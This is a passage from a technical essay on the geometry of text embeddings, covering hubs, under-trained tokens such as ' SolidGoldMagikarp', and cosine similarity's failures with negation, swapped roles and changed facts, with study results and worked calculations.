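The last term is small because a is nearly at right angles to any fixed direction. If r is the typical length of a, almost every token is therefore at about the same distance from p, namely

√(‖m − p‖² + r²)

For the origin, GPT-J's figures give √(1.718² + 1.003²), or 1.99, which is the radius of the supposed outer shell. Measuring from any other point would give another shell. The formula also predicts the similar distances between random pairs of tokens, which led the post to suggest a kind of repulsion between them. If p is a typical token, nearly all the others are about 1.42 away.

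The Gaussian picture doesn't explain why the centroid lies so far from the origin, which is the shared component discussed in the previous section. It also predicts a narrower band of distances from the centroid than the real one. If GPT-J's tokens varied equally in all 4,096 directions, nearly all would be between 0.97 and 1.04 from the centroid, but the actual band runs from 0.9 to 1.1. About 1,000 tokens lie closer than 0.9, some as close as 0.06, which would be practically impossible in such a cloud.

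### The nearest neighbours of a meaningless vector

We can estimate how close a random vector comes to its nearest token. The chance that one token's cosine with it exceeds t falls roughly as e^(−dt²/2). Among n tokens, the best cosine is near the value of t at which we expect one token to exceed it, so n e^(−dt²/2) = 1, and

best cosine ≈ √(2 ln n / d)

The table applies this to a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, assuming that they are spread evenly in all directions.

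| Dimensions | Standard deviation of a random cosine | Best cosine among 50,257 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.17 |
| 1,280 | 0.028 | 0.13 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.07 |
| 12,288 | 0.009 | 0.04 |

The formula slightly overestimates the cosine. In 1,280 dimensions, a more careful calculation gives about 0.12 for the nearest token and about 0.10 for the tenth nearest. Adding more vectors changes these values little, because the formula depends only on the logarithm of n. The nearest of a billion random vectors in 1,536 dimensions would still have a cosine of only about 0.16.

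The top candidates are also very close together. The expected gap between the best and second-best token in 1,280 dimensions is about 0.006, so a tiny change in the vector can swap them. Lopez Fune warns that this makes document search unstable, but he tested only sets of 500 random points. A trained encoder gives a question and its answer a much higher cosine than two random vectors have, so small changes are unlikely to separate them. The warning applies mainly to queries with no good match in the collection, for which a search engine still returns ten results.

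The interpretability researcher Sam Marks drew random vectors in the embedding space of GPT-2-large, which has 1,280 dimensions, and listed the ten tokens with the highest cosine similarity to each. He estimated by eye that in perhaps a fifth of the lists, several tokens had something obvious in common. In one list, for example, many were present-tense verbs in the third person singular. Most lists had no obvious theme. One contained both " female" and " alt", whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of only 0.06 with each other.

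The geometry predicts jumbled lists of nearest tokens. If two tokens each have a cosine of 0.12 with a vector and are otherwise unrelated, the expected cosine between them is 0.12², or 0.014, so their shared closeness to the vector is almost no evidence that they are close to each other. For their expected cosine to reach 0.5, each would need a cosine of 0.71 with the vector. Themes occasionally appear because some groups of tokens, such as verb forms, are so close to each other that their scores rise and fall together.

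Researchers often describe an unknown internal state by listing its nearest tokens. If a fifth of random vectors produce a themed list, such a list is weak evidence that a vector represents the theme. A researcher who examined 100 random vectors would find about 20 themed lists and could publish only those.

Random directions look even more meaningful in other settings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT's vectors for sentences from four text collections. The researchers chose a direction, gathered the sentences that scored highest along it and asked annotators whether they saw a pattern.

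| How the sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest along one coordinate | 25 | 80% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

The annotators seldom saw patterns in random sentences, so the patterns they reported were real. Sentences that score high along almost any direction resemble each other, perhaps because BERT's sentence vectors vary mostly in a few directions. But this resemblance wasn't evidence that the model used a coordinate for anything in particular. Automating the judgement doesn't remove the problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automated scores for descriptions of such patterns failed to separate trained models from models with random weights.

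Neighbour lists need a random baseline. A researcher can draw random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, list their neighbours in the same way, and ask someone to judge whether each list has a theme without knowing which lists are real. If the rater finds a theme in 60% of the real lists and 20% of the random ones, the difference is evidence about the model.

The scores also need a baseline, and the usual threshold for a single pair is too low for a list of nearest neighbours. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* treats a cosine of more than three standard deviations, or 0.108 in 768 dimensions, as significant. That is reasonable for two vectors chosen in advance, but in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, about 68 will exceed the threshold by chance for any random vector. All ten of its nearest neighbours would therefore count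 as significant. When vectors share a large component, as in GPT-J, even unrelated pairs exceed the threshold.

### How hubs arise

In high dimensions, some vectors turn up as neighbours far more often than others. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) defines N_k(x) as the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average of N_k(x) over all points is k, since every point has k neighbours. A hub is a point whose count is far above this average. Because the total is fixed, hubs leave other points, called antihubs, with low or zero counts.

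Radovanović and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution and counted how often each was among another point's five nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. The skewness of these counts is zero if their distribution is symmetric and large if a few points have very high counts.

| Dimensions | Skewness of the counts | Correlation of a point's count with its distance from the mean |
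|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 2.06 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 19.21 | −0.87 |

In three dimensions, no point appeared on many more nearest-neighbour lists than the rest, but in 100 dimensions some points appeared on hundreds, and these were the points closest to the mean.

In any number of dimensions, a point near the mean is closer on average to the other points. This hardly matters in three dimensions, because a point at the edge has neighbours at the edge that are much closer to it than the mean is. In 100 dimensions no points are close together, so a small advantage decides the ranking. A typical point is about 10 from the mean and 14.1 from other points. A point two standard deviations closer to the mean, at about 8.6, is on average 13.2 from the others. That difference of 0.9 is about one standard deviation of the distances from a given point. If a typical point has a 1 in 2,000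 chance of being within a certain short distance of another point, the more central point has a chance of roughly 1 in 80.

Real data is less extreme because its numbers are not independent. Across 50 datasets, skewness correlated at 0.62 with the number of dimensions, but at 0.80 with the estimated number in which the data really varied. Shuffling the values within each column, which destroys the relationships between columns, generally made hubs stronger. Real data also forms clusters, and its hubs tend to lie near the centre of their own cluster rather than the centre of the whole set.

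However, hubs did not appear with cosine similarity on normally distributed data centred on the origin. Cosine ignores length, so being close to the mean does not make a point more similar to the others, and no direction is more central than another. If the data is off-centre, directions near that of the mean become central. This is another reason to centre vectors before comparing them, although clusters can still produce hubs afterwards.

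### Harmful and harmless hubs

Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five language models with about seven or eight billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo, OPT, Mistral and Llama. They fed the models 50,000 fragments of 20 words from each of three text collections, and called an item a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others.

They first treated the tokens a model considers most probable after a fragment as that fragment's nearest neighbours. Every model had at least one token among the ten most probable for more than 10,000 fragments. These hubs were "the", "and", commas and line breaks, which often do come next. How often a hub appeared as a neighbour correlated at 0.63 or more with its frequency in the text. The correlation also depended on the kind of text used to measure frequency. For Pythia on a mixed collection, it was 0.71 with word frequencies from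 that collection but only 0.25 with those from a collection of books.

When Pythia's top prediction was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. Part of this gap may be because common words are easier to predict, but it shows that these hubs are not a malfunction. Nielsen and colleagues also proved that this kind of closeness doesn't become uniform as dimensions increase, unless the model gives all tokens nearly equal probability.

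The hubs were harmful when the researchers compared vectors in ways the model itself does not. By Euclidean distance between internal states, some fragments were neighbours of many others with unrelated content. Between unembeddings, the most frequent neighbours were mostly junk:

- long runs of spaces in Pythia
- padding markers and a placeholder called "madeupword0000" in OPT
- fragments of words such as "supernat" and "careg" in OLMo

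How often these tokens appeared as neighbours was unrelated to how common they were. The standard explanation for hubs is that distances concentrate in a narrow band away from zero. Distances between unembeddings did this only in Pythia and OPT, but the other three models also had junk hubs, so the explanation is incomplete. Anyone who uses unembeddings to find words with similar meanings should first check whether the same tokens keep turning up.

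Hubs also affect search. *HypRAG* (2026) tested 6,980 queries on 100,000 passages, with ten results per query. With one version of its experimental encoder, which represents each text by the vector of a single marker token, about 2,550 passages filled all 69,800 result places, and the other 97.45% were never retrieved. Any encoder would have left out at least 30% of the passages, because there were fewer places than passages. The paper attributes the concentration of results to a method of combining vectors that pulls them towards the centre of the space.

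In image search, many wrong results are hubs. Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *TowerBridge*, found that when one version of CLIP returned the wrong image for a caption, that image was a hub 41% of the time. The median across 21 versions was 28%. They had GPT-6 Astra inspect and edit the weights of 13 of these models, then turned its most common kind of edit into a fixed recipe. The recipe finds directions along which captions agree more with wrong images than with right ones, shrinks a quarter of all directions by 10%, and then repeats the step with less shrinkage.

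This lowered the median from 28% to 19%, and search improved in all 21 models. Deleting the leading directions altogether made every model worse, so those directions also carry useful information. Other methods correct the encoder's scores without changing the encoder, usually by lowering the scores of items that rank highly for many unrelated queries. One example is *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025), which describes hubs as a largely unaddressed problem in searches between text, images, video and audio.

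An attacker can also make a hub on purpose. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) cites an attack by Zhang and colleagues on a text-to-image search system. They used 100 queries to construct a single hub, which became the top result for 84% of the test queries.

### " SolidGoldMagikarp" and other under-trained tokens

The best-known hubs in a language model are the strange tokens described in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023). Rumbelow and Watkins found them by accident when they sorted the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters, many of which had a clear theme, and looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre. The same few tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", were nearest to the centres of unrelated clusters, often without belonging to those clusters.

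They turned out to be among the tokens closest to the centroid of the whole vocabulary. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from the centroid, while the average token is 1.003 away. This is enough to explain why it is near so many clusters. Suppose the tokens in a large cluster are all at distance r from the centroid, and that after centring they have a cosine of c with each other. Then the cluster's centre is

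- √c · r from the centroid
- √(1 − c) · r from each of its own tokens

If c is 0.3, these distances are 0.55r and 0.84r, so a token at the centroid is closer to the cluster's centre than any of the cluster's members are. The same is true whenever c is below 0.5.

Single tokens have the same problem. An ordinary GPT-J token is at a distance of about 1.0 from " SolidGoldMagikarp" but 1.42 from an unrelated token. Another token can be closer to it than " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only if the two have a centred cosine above 0.5. Uncentred cosine doesn't help, because " SolidGoldMagikarp" has a cosine of about 0.86 with a typical token, while two random tokens average 0.75. In the follow-up *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins remark that such tokens seem "closer to everything than anything else is", and credit a commenter with identifying them as hubs.

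When Rumbelow and Watkins asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat these tokens, it often evaded the request, produced a different word or insulted the user. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". GPT-J, prompted with examples, correctly copied only 17 of 85 such strings, but it copied all 100 ordinary words and all 100 nonsense strings.

The likely cause is that the developers built the vocabulary from one set of text and trained the models on another. The vocabulary came from text scraped from the web, and many of the odd tokens look like remnants of Reddit threads, online shops and game logs. The training text was more carefully selected and hardly contained these strings, so the models barely learned what to do with them.

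It is less clear why such tokens end up near the centroid. In GPT-J, dozens of them lie within 0.07 of a point that is 1.7 from the origin. Random starting points would normally be scattered around the origin, so something probably moved these tokens there together. This is evidence against the common suggestion that they stayed close to where they started. In GPT-2-xl, such tokens are unusually far from the centroid, and the tokens nearest to it are common ones such as " It" and " That". Distance from the centroid can therefore flag suspicious tokens, but whether they are unusually near or far depends on the model.

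*explaining solidgoldmagikarp by looking at it from random* suggests why a model might benefit from giving a token a central position. If a token's vector lies inside the cloud, it is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors. Its score is then the same weighted average of their scores, so it can never exceed all of them, as in the earlier example of three unembeddings. If a model uses the same vectors for input and output, as the original GPT did, the inner token can never be its top prediction, which is the right behaviour for a string that never occurs in training.

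To test whether the weird tokens lie inside the cloud, the post drew three million random directions and recorded which GPT-J token had the largest dot product with each. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 never came first, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 84 others of the 133 that Rumbelow and Watkins had classed as truly weird. In a control with random embeddings, every token came first at least 16 times. The test can't prove that a token is inside the cloud, because one that sticks out only slightly might also never come first in three million draws. Being inside the cloud also doesn't explain the other 48 weird tokens, which each came first at least once.

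The experiment also shows that which tokens are hubs depends heavily on the measure. When tokens were ranked by dot product with a random direction, those that came first most often included "gif" and "kids", which are among the farthest from GPT-J's centroid. " SolidGoldMagikarp" never came first, although by Euclidean distance it is close to almost every other token and "gif" is close to very few.

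*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes a systematic way to find under-trained tokens. The method uses a model's tokeniser and weights to identify candidates, then confirms them by prompting the model. Typically between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary is under-trained. The results differ between models that share a vocabulary. For example, the method confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. Removing the confirmed tokens before searching for neighbours is an easy precaution, though it won't remove hubs that have other causes.

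## Differences in meaning that closeness misses

A hub lies close to unrelated items because of its position in the space. Texts can also be close because they share words, contexts or a topic, as training intends, and still differ in the one respect that matters. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, an audit of software that relies on cosine similarity, Frias (2026) reports a cosine of 0.96 between an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness and an instruction to give it to them.

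### Related words and similar words

Two sets of human ratings show how relatedness differs from similarity. In WordSim-353, from the early 2000s, raters gave high scores to words that are related but not similar. Felix Hill, Roi Reichart and Anna Korhonen built SimLex-999 in the 2010s to correct this, and told their raters to score only similarity. "Clothes" and "closet" score 8.00 out of 10 in WordSim-353 but 1.96 in SimLex-999. The antonyms "old" and "new" score 1.58 in SimLex-999.

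Word vectors correlate better with human ratings when those ratings give related words high scores, as WordSim-353 does. In Carrington and colleagues' tests, word2vec's correlation was 0.700 with WordSim-353 but 0.441 with SimLex-999. SimLex-999 may be harder for other reasons, such as its larger share of verbs and adjectives.

A measure that compares whole sets of contexts can separate related words such as "coffee" and "cup", but it will still place antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" close together, because they share most of their contexts. So do siblings, which are members of the same category, such as "cat" and "dog". The same problem occurs with whole sentences. Frias cites a study of biomedical text by Kathrin Blagec and colleagues in which sentence pairs with an antonym or a negation had average cosines of 0.93 to 0.999. In every model they tested, these pairs scored higher than pairs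 with similar meanings.

### Antonyms in a Turkish synonym graph

A thesaurus built by grouping close vectors will therefore include antonyms and siblings as well as synonyms. Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026) tackled this problem for 15 million Turkish terms in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*.

They first trained an encoder on Turkish synonyms, retrieved each term's 100 nearest neighbours, and kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.70. About 1.3 billion of a possible 1.5 billion pairs passed this cutoff.

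A second model then read the two terms of each pair together and classified them as synonyms, antonyms or siblings. The researchers trained it on 843,000 labelled pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled about 827,000 of them for $65, and the rest came from a dictionary. The researchers kept a pair if the classifier called it synonymous with a confidence of at least 0.70, unless reversing the order of the terms changed the answer to "antonym". About 520 million pairs survived. Roughly 60% of the close pairs were therefore antonyms, siblings or too doubtful to keep, even though the encoder had learned from synonyms.

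Grouping the remaining pairs raised another difficulty, because a chain of plausible links can lead to an unrelated word. The Turkish word "acı" means both "spicy" and "pain", so it can connect "hot" to "sadness" and then to "depression". Chains can drift this way even without ambiguous words. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.85 are about 32 degrees apart, so the ends of a chain of three such links can be about 95 degrees apart, with a cosine slightly below zero.

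To prevent this, the researchers let a term join a group only if it was a synonym of more than 51% of the members. If a term qualified for several groups, they kept it only in the one with which it shared the most synonyms. This produced 2.9 million groups, with a median of 3 terms and a maximum of 86. The method also discarded some real meanings. For example, "yüz" means both "face" and "hundred", but it ended up only with the words for "face".

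The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.92 for antonyms and 0.94 for siblings, but only 0.83 for synonyms. About a quarter of the test pairs it classified as synonyms had a different label. Most of the labels came from Gemini, so these figures largely measure agreement with another model. Tosun and colleagues did not measure how many antonyms remain in the finished groups, although they call their graph antonym-free.

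### Negated sentences

Negating a sentence often changes only one word. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) used SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder, to compare three versions of a long sentence about university grants. The original says that additional funding "may be available". The version with "may very well be available" had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while the version with "may not be available" scored higher, at 0.98.

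The example is imperfect. Funding that may be available may also not be available, so the original and the negated version can both be true. The two edits also differ in length, since the negation adds one word and the other edit adds two.

Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*. They compared three sentences with "Global warming is real", using the encoder MPNet and a version they had trained further on negation.

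| Claim about global warming | MPNet | After training on negation |
|---|---|---|
| It is a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| The evidence for it is insufficient | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| It is undoubtedly real | 0.78 | 0.85 |

MPNet scored the denial higher than the emphatic agreement, probably because the denial is short and shares the original's wording.

The NevIR benchmark tests whether search models handle negation. Each item has two queries that differ by a negation and two documents, one right for each query. A model passes only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time, but MPNet passed only 8.1%. A model can score below chance because, if it ignores the negation, it ranks the documents in the same order for both queries and fails the item.

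In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer encoders on 63,372 pairs of documents. They began with 284 search topics and the claims that a good answer to each should cover. A language model wrote a negation of each claim, then edited the documents that supported the claim so that they supported the negation. In one document's description of a child's white blood cell count, "will return to normal" became "often remains elevated". Two people checked 120 pairs. One judged the negation a genuine contradiction in 90% of them, and the other in 78%.

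When an edit reversed a claim by changing less than 2% of a document, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 58% of pairs, and a recent encoder from Jina did so in 56%. BM25, an older formula that scores documents by the query words they contain, scored the original higher in 84%. But BM25 can't interpret negation, so this result must come from changes in word counts or length. The query also names only a topic, not which version of the claim is wanted, so scoring the original higher in only half the pairs would not be an error. The size of the score change is more informative. Reversing the claim typically changed Qwen3's score by about 0.01.

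An encoder can represent negation and still give a phrase and its negation similar vectors. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracted the vector for a concept from the vector for "not" plus that concept in a model for images and text. The difference pointed in a similar direction for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62, which suggests a consistent signal for "not". But the difference was only 31% as long as the vectors themselves. If both vectors have length one, that corresponds to a cosine of 1 − 0.31²/2, or 0.95, between the concept and its negation.

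*NSFL* (2026) uses this signal without retraining the encoder. It scores a document d against both the negated query and its affirmative version, then computes

adjusted score = 2 × s(negated query, d) − s(affirmative query, d)

This doubles the effect of the negation. Suppose a recipe with sugar scores 0.80 for "cakes with sugar" and 0.76 for "cakes without sugar", while a sugar-free recipe scores 0.70 and 0.72. Plain cosine ranks the sugary recipe first for both queries. For "cakes without sugar", the adjusted scores are 0.72 for the sugary recipe and 0.74 for the sugar-free one, so the sugar-free recipe ranks first. The method raised encoders' pass rates on NevIR by 19 to 25 percentage points, but a search engine would have to construct the affirmative query itself.

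### Swapped roles and word order

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words. If an encoder averaged their token embeddings, the two sentences would have identical vectors and a cosine of 1. Modern encoders mix information between words before they produce a vector, so they can separate the sentences, but often only slightly.

In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on ordinary questions and answers. Pairs of sentences with swapped roles scored nearly as high as questions paired with their correct answers. Pairs that differed only in a spatial relation, such as left and right, had cosines close to 1.

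Audio encoders also have trouble distinguishing which word a negation applies to. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) changed which of the sounds in a description was negated. The original and changed descriptions had an average similarity of 0.90 in WAVE-7B and 0.70 in CLAP. When the sounds themselves changed, the average in CLAP was 0.58. When a query excluded a sound, both models tended to score recordings that contained it higher than recordings that didn't.

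Contrastive training does little to teach an encoder roles. The caption "a red car and a blue dog" is normally contrasted with captions about kitchens or football, which the encoder can rule out from the words alone, and almost never with "a blue car and a red dog". In *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, Lo (2026) calculated how much this matters for a loss that compares the right caption with one wrong caption at a time.

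Suppose an encoder ignores which colour goes with which object. When the wrong caption contains the same words as the right one, it gives both the same score and a probability of one half, so its loss is log 2, or 0.69. In nearly all other comparisons it loses almost nothing. If a fraction π of the comparisons use captions with the same words, learning the roles can therefore reduce the average loss by at most about

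π log 2

If one in 10,000 comparisons is of this kind, the possible gain is 0.00007. Lo also showed that an encoder that systematically reversed the roles would have only a tiny additional loss, also proportional to π. His proof doesn't depend on the network's design, although he applied it to image and text encoders.

### Changed facts and changed wording

Changing one name or number can make a text false while leaving almost all of its wording intact. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, used a language model to produce two versions of each of 83,263 texts. One was a near-copy with a single false detail, such as "beryllium" for "magnesium" in a physics abstract. The other kept the facts but changed the style and was usually longer. On 8,327 test cases, embeddings from a small encoder had an average cosine similarity to the original of 0.992 for the false near-copy and 0.827 for the faithful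 rewrite. The false version scored higher in 99.58% of cases.

Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, found almost the opposite. They took sentences from Wikipedia before and after factual edits, 61% of which changed a number and 21% a name. They made each query by translating one of the two sentences into German and back, which reworded it lightly. They then compared the query's cosine similarity to the sentence it agreed with and to the one it contradicted. The contradicting sentence scored higher in only 1.2% of 3,932 queries.

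The amount of rewording probably explains most of the difference. Adeola's faithful rewrites averaged 574 words, against 116 for the originals, and the more they expanded the text, the worse they scored. Banerjee and Usbeck kept only paraphrases that preserved every number and capitalised word, so the agreeing sentence nearly always matched the query on the detail that mattered. A changed fact can affect an embedding, but a large change in wording easily outweighs that effect.

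Frias tested how meaning and wording affect embeddings by varying them separately. In naturally written examples, a reversed instruction shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, while a faithful restatement shared only 6%. The reversal moved the vector less than the restatement in all 180 comparisons. When the two had similar word overlap with the original, the reversal moved the vector more in 29 of 36 comparisons. With wording matched, the two best encoders scored a faithful version above a reversed one 79% to 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. The encoder in the software he audited stayed near chance. His test had only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording, so the exact figures are uncertain.

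In real uses, the texts being compared seldom have matched wording. The audited program compared rewritten instructions with the originals and flagged any pair whose cosine fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 changes that broke the meaning, whose cosines ranged from 0.83 to 0.9997. Changes from "must" to "should" and changes in quantities were harder to detect than negation. No threshold would have separated the harmful changes from the 15 faithful rewrites, which scored between 0.87 and 0.99, within the same range.

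Style has a similar effect. The encoder in Adeola's study gave texts with the same content but different styles an average cosine of 0.79, well below the 0.99 for texts that differed by one fact. But contradictions can score low. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the same encoder gave an average of 0.52 when the second sentence followed from the first, 0.43 when it might or might not be true, and 0.30 when it contradicted the first. SNLI's contradictions often describe a different scene, so their wording changes along with their meaning.

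### What training on hard negatives repairs and costs

If contrastive training rarely includes a sentence and its denial, the obvious fix is to add such pairs as hard negatives. Truong and colleagues did this with about 31,000 sentences. GPT-3.5 wrote four negations of each sentence to serve as negatives and two cautious versions, with words such as "probably", to serve as positives. Adeola used the false near-copies as negatives and the faithful rewrites as positives. Ralev and colleagues supplemented ordinary search data with negatives that changed the negation, roles or spatial relations.

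| Study | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | NevIR items passed rose from 8.1% to 40.6% | Average search score fell from 43.1 to 35.8 |
| Adeola | Faithful rewrite ranked first in 29.4% of cases, up from 0.4% | Accuracy in finding the same content in other styles fell from 98.8% to 88.4% |
| Ralev and colleagues | Similarity fell clearly for negation and spatial changes, less clearly for roles | Search scores fell by 8–9% on three small encoders and 40% on a larger one |

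The repairs help but don't fully solve the problem. Adeola's trained encoder still ranked the false version first in about 70% of cases, which is worse than chance, although it had moved in the right direction on 98.5% of them. A language model that processes the query and both documents together does much better. In Truong and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct passed 74% of NevIR items without special training, but running such a model on every document in a large collection would take a lot of computation.

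These drawbacks come partly from the new training examples. Adeola's positive examples preserved every fact, so the encoder learned to treat an omission as a difference. The cosine between one football summary and its article fell from 0.91 to 0.45 because the summary left out details, although experts had rated it fully accurate. Another summary combined names from an article about Liverpool with false claims, and its cosine with that article rose from 0.41 to 0.89. The encoder had become more sensitive to some changed facts but gave shared names too much weight.

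Ralev and colleagues attribute the loss in search quality to the vector having less room to group texts by topic when it must also separate near-copies. However, they trained both versions of each encoder for the same time, so the version with extra negatives may also have seen fewer ordinary examples. Truong and colleagues' results do suggest that the negations themselves lower search quality. On a smaller set of search tasks, training only on negations lowered the score from 48.5 to 30.9, while training only on cautious versions gave a score of 48.8.

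Poor negatives can make the problem worse. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) warns that many of the highest-scoring "wrong" documents in search data are unlabelled correct answers, so training pushes good matches apart. Negatives written by a language model avoid this mislabelling but can have a recognisable style. An encoder can learn to detect that style instead of the difference in meaning, according to *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026).

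Banerjee and Usbeck found such a shortcut in benchmarks for retrieving contradictions. They replaced the learned representation of every query with the average over all queries, so the trained part of the score could no longer compare a passage with its query. Their method kept 79% to 95% of its advantage over cosine similarity, because it had mostly learned to recognise what generated contradictions look like. A model cannot solve their Wikipedia benchmark by recognising style, because each sentence is the right answer to one query and the wrong answer to another.

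### Text constructed to score high

The misleading pairs so far have shared words or a topic, but people can also optimise unrelated text so that its vector lies close to a chosen target, as the attack on image search in the previous section did with a deliberately made hub. Abrishamchian and colleagues note that encoders can be brittle to small changes designed to mislead them.

Such collisions show that close vectors do not guarantee similar meaning for every possible input. Models are trained on ordinary text, which places few constraints on the vectors of strings that nobody would normally write. High similarity scores on a benchmark are therefore evidence only about texts like the ones it contains. If an author has a reason to make a document rank highly, the document may be close to a query because of the author's efforts rather than its meaning.

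### When a denial is the right result

Defenders of embeddings can reply that these are failures only for some purposes. Someone searching for evidence on whether coffee raises blood pressure should find studies on both sides. An encoder that placed the two groups of studies far apart would make the search miss one of them. On this view, Qwen3's near-equal scores for documents and their negated versions are appropriate for a topic search.

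The reply is right about topic search, and it fits OpenAI's statement that its embeddings measure relatedness. But near-equal scores don't guarantee that a search will cover both sides. When Abrishamchian and colleagues added the negated claims and documents to their collections, the share of claims covered by the top 20 results fell by about 18 percentage points for the two encoders and 14.5 for BM25. Some decline was inevitable because the same number of results had to cover more claims.

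A program that removes duplicates must keep both a statement and its denial. Frias tested a common filter that discards a document if its cosine with another is at least 0.95. The filter dropped the disagreeing document 20% to 90% of the time, depending on the encoder. A fact-checker may want the denial first, and would count cosine's success on the Wikipedia edits as a failure, because it ranked the contradiction first in only 1.2% of queries.

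Banerjee and Usbeck's own method adds a second score that rises when two texts give different values for the same thing, and it ranked the contradiction first in 39.9% of queries. The method mostly learned to recognise numbers by their form, regardless of their size, so it gives "about 1,200" and "1,250" as high a contradiction score as "1,200" and "9,000".

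## What one score and one vector cannot represent

Better training can reduce errors like those with negation, but some limits come from representing a text as one vector or a comparison as one score. They follow from a geometric guarantee that two vectors close enough to a third can't be far from each other.

### How far closeness carries over

The angle between vectors a and c is never more than the angle between a and b plus the angle between b and c. If cos(a, b) = x and cos(b, c) = y, both at least 0, the formula for the cosine of a sum of angles gives

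cos(a, c) ≥ xy − √((1 − x²)(1 − y²))

*A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) derives this bound and shows it is tighter than the one that follows from Euclidean distance. *Accelerating Spherical k-Means* (2021) uses it to skip needless comparisons when clustering vectors.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the cosines fall. The last column below gives the usual result in high dimensions, the product of the two cosines.

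| Cosine of each link | Guaranteed cosine between the ends | Usual cosine between the ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 |

If A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and so do B and C, then the similarity of A and C is at least 0.62. This minimum is not very informative if all the vectors share a large component. In GPT-J, random pairs of tokens have an average similarity of 0.75, so a minimum of 0.62 doesn't show that A and C are closer than average.

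Programmers often turn cosine similarity into a distance by computing 1 − cosine, but this quantity doesn't obey the triangle inequality. For three vectors at 0°, 30° and 60°, each 30° step has a distance of 0.13, but the distance from the first vector to the last is 0.50, almost twice the sum of the steps. A search index that relies on the triangle inequality should use the angle instead.

The blog post *Cosine similarity does not satisfy the triangle inequality* suggests that failing the inequality might be an advantage. A lion resembles a king as a symbol and a house cat as an animal, but kings and house cats are not similar. However, the angles between vectors still satisfy the triangle inequality, so if "king" and "house cat" are at right angles, "lion" can't have a cosine above 0.71 with both.

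### How people judge similarity

In *Features of similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky questioned whether distances can represent similarity. A distance is the same in both directions, but people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. They also prefer saying that an ellipse is like a circle to saying that a circle is like an ellipse. Tversky's example against the triangle inequality was that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are hardly similar.

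He proposed comparing sets of features instead. If A and B are the features of a and b, his contrast model is

similarity of a to b = θ f(A and B) − α f(A only) − β f(B only)

Here f measures how much a set of features matters, and θ, α and β are weights. When α is larger than β, features that only a has lower the similarity more than features that only b has. Suppose someone knows four features of North Korea and ten of China, with three in common. If θ is 1, α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.4 − 0.7, or 1.9. The similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 2.8 − 0.1, or 0.1.

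The evidence against symmetry is stronger than the evidence against the triangle inequality. Dissimilarity ratings have no natural zero, so researchers can add the same constant to all of them, and a large enough constant makes any set of ratings satisfy the triangle inequality.

Another test is word association, in which researchers give people a word and record the first word that comes to mind. "Asteroid" may suggest "belt", and "belt" may suggest "buckle", but "asteroid" rarely suggests "buckle". According to *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017), Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum found in 2007 that vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older method, could not account for this pattern or for asymmetries in association data.

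The 2017 paper found the same problem when researchers tried to use word2vec and GloVe to reproduce people's judgements of analogies. *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) gives one of the examples. Nurse is to patient roughly as mother is to baby, and mother is to baby roughly as frog is to tadpole, but nurse and patient make a poor analogy with frog and tadpole.

A language model can still contain information about asymmetries in how words relate, which cosine discards. *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?* (2020) used BERT to estimate how likely one word is given another, then compared the estimates for each pair in both directions. The asymmetries correlated with human association data, while cosine poorly represented how BERT relates word meanings.

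### Similar in what respect?

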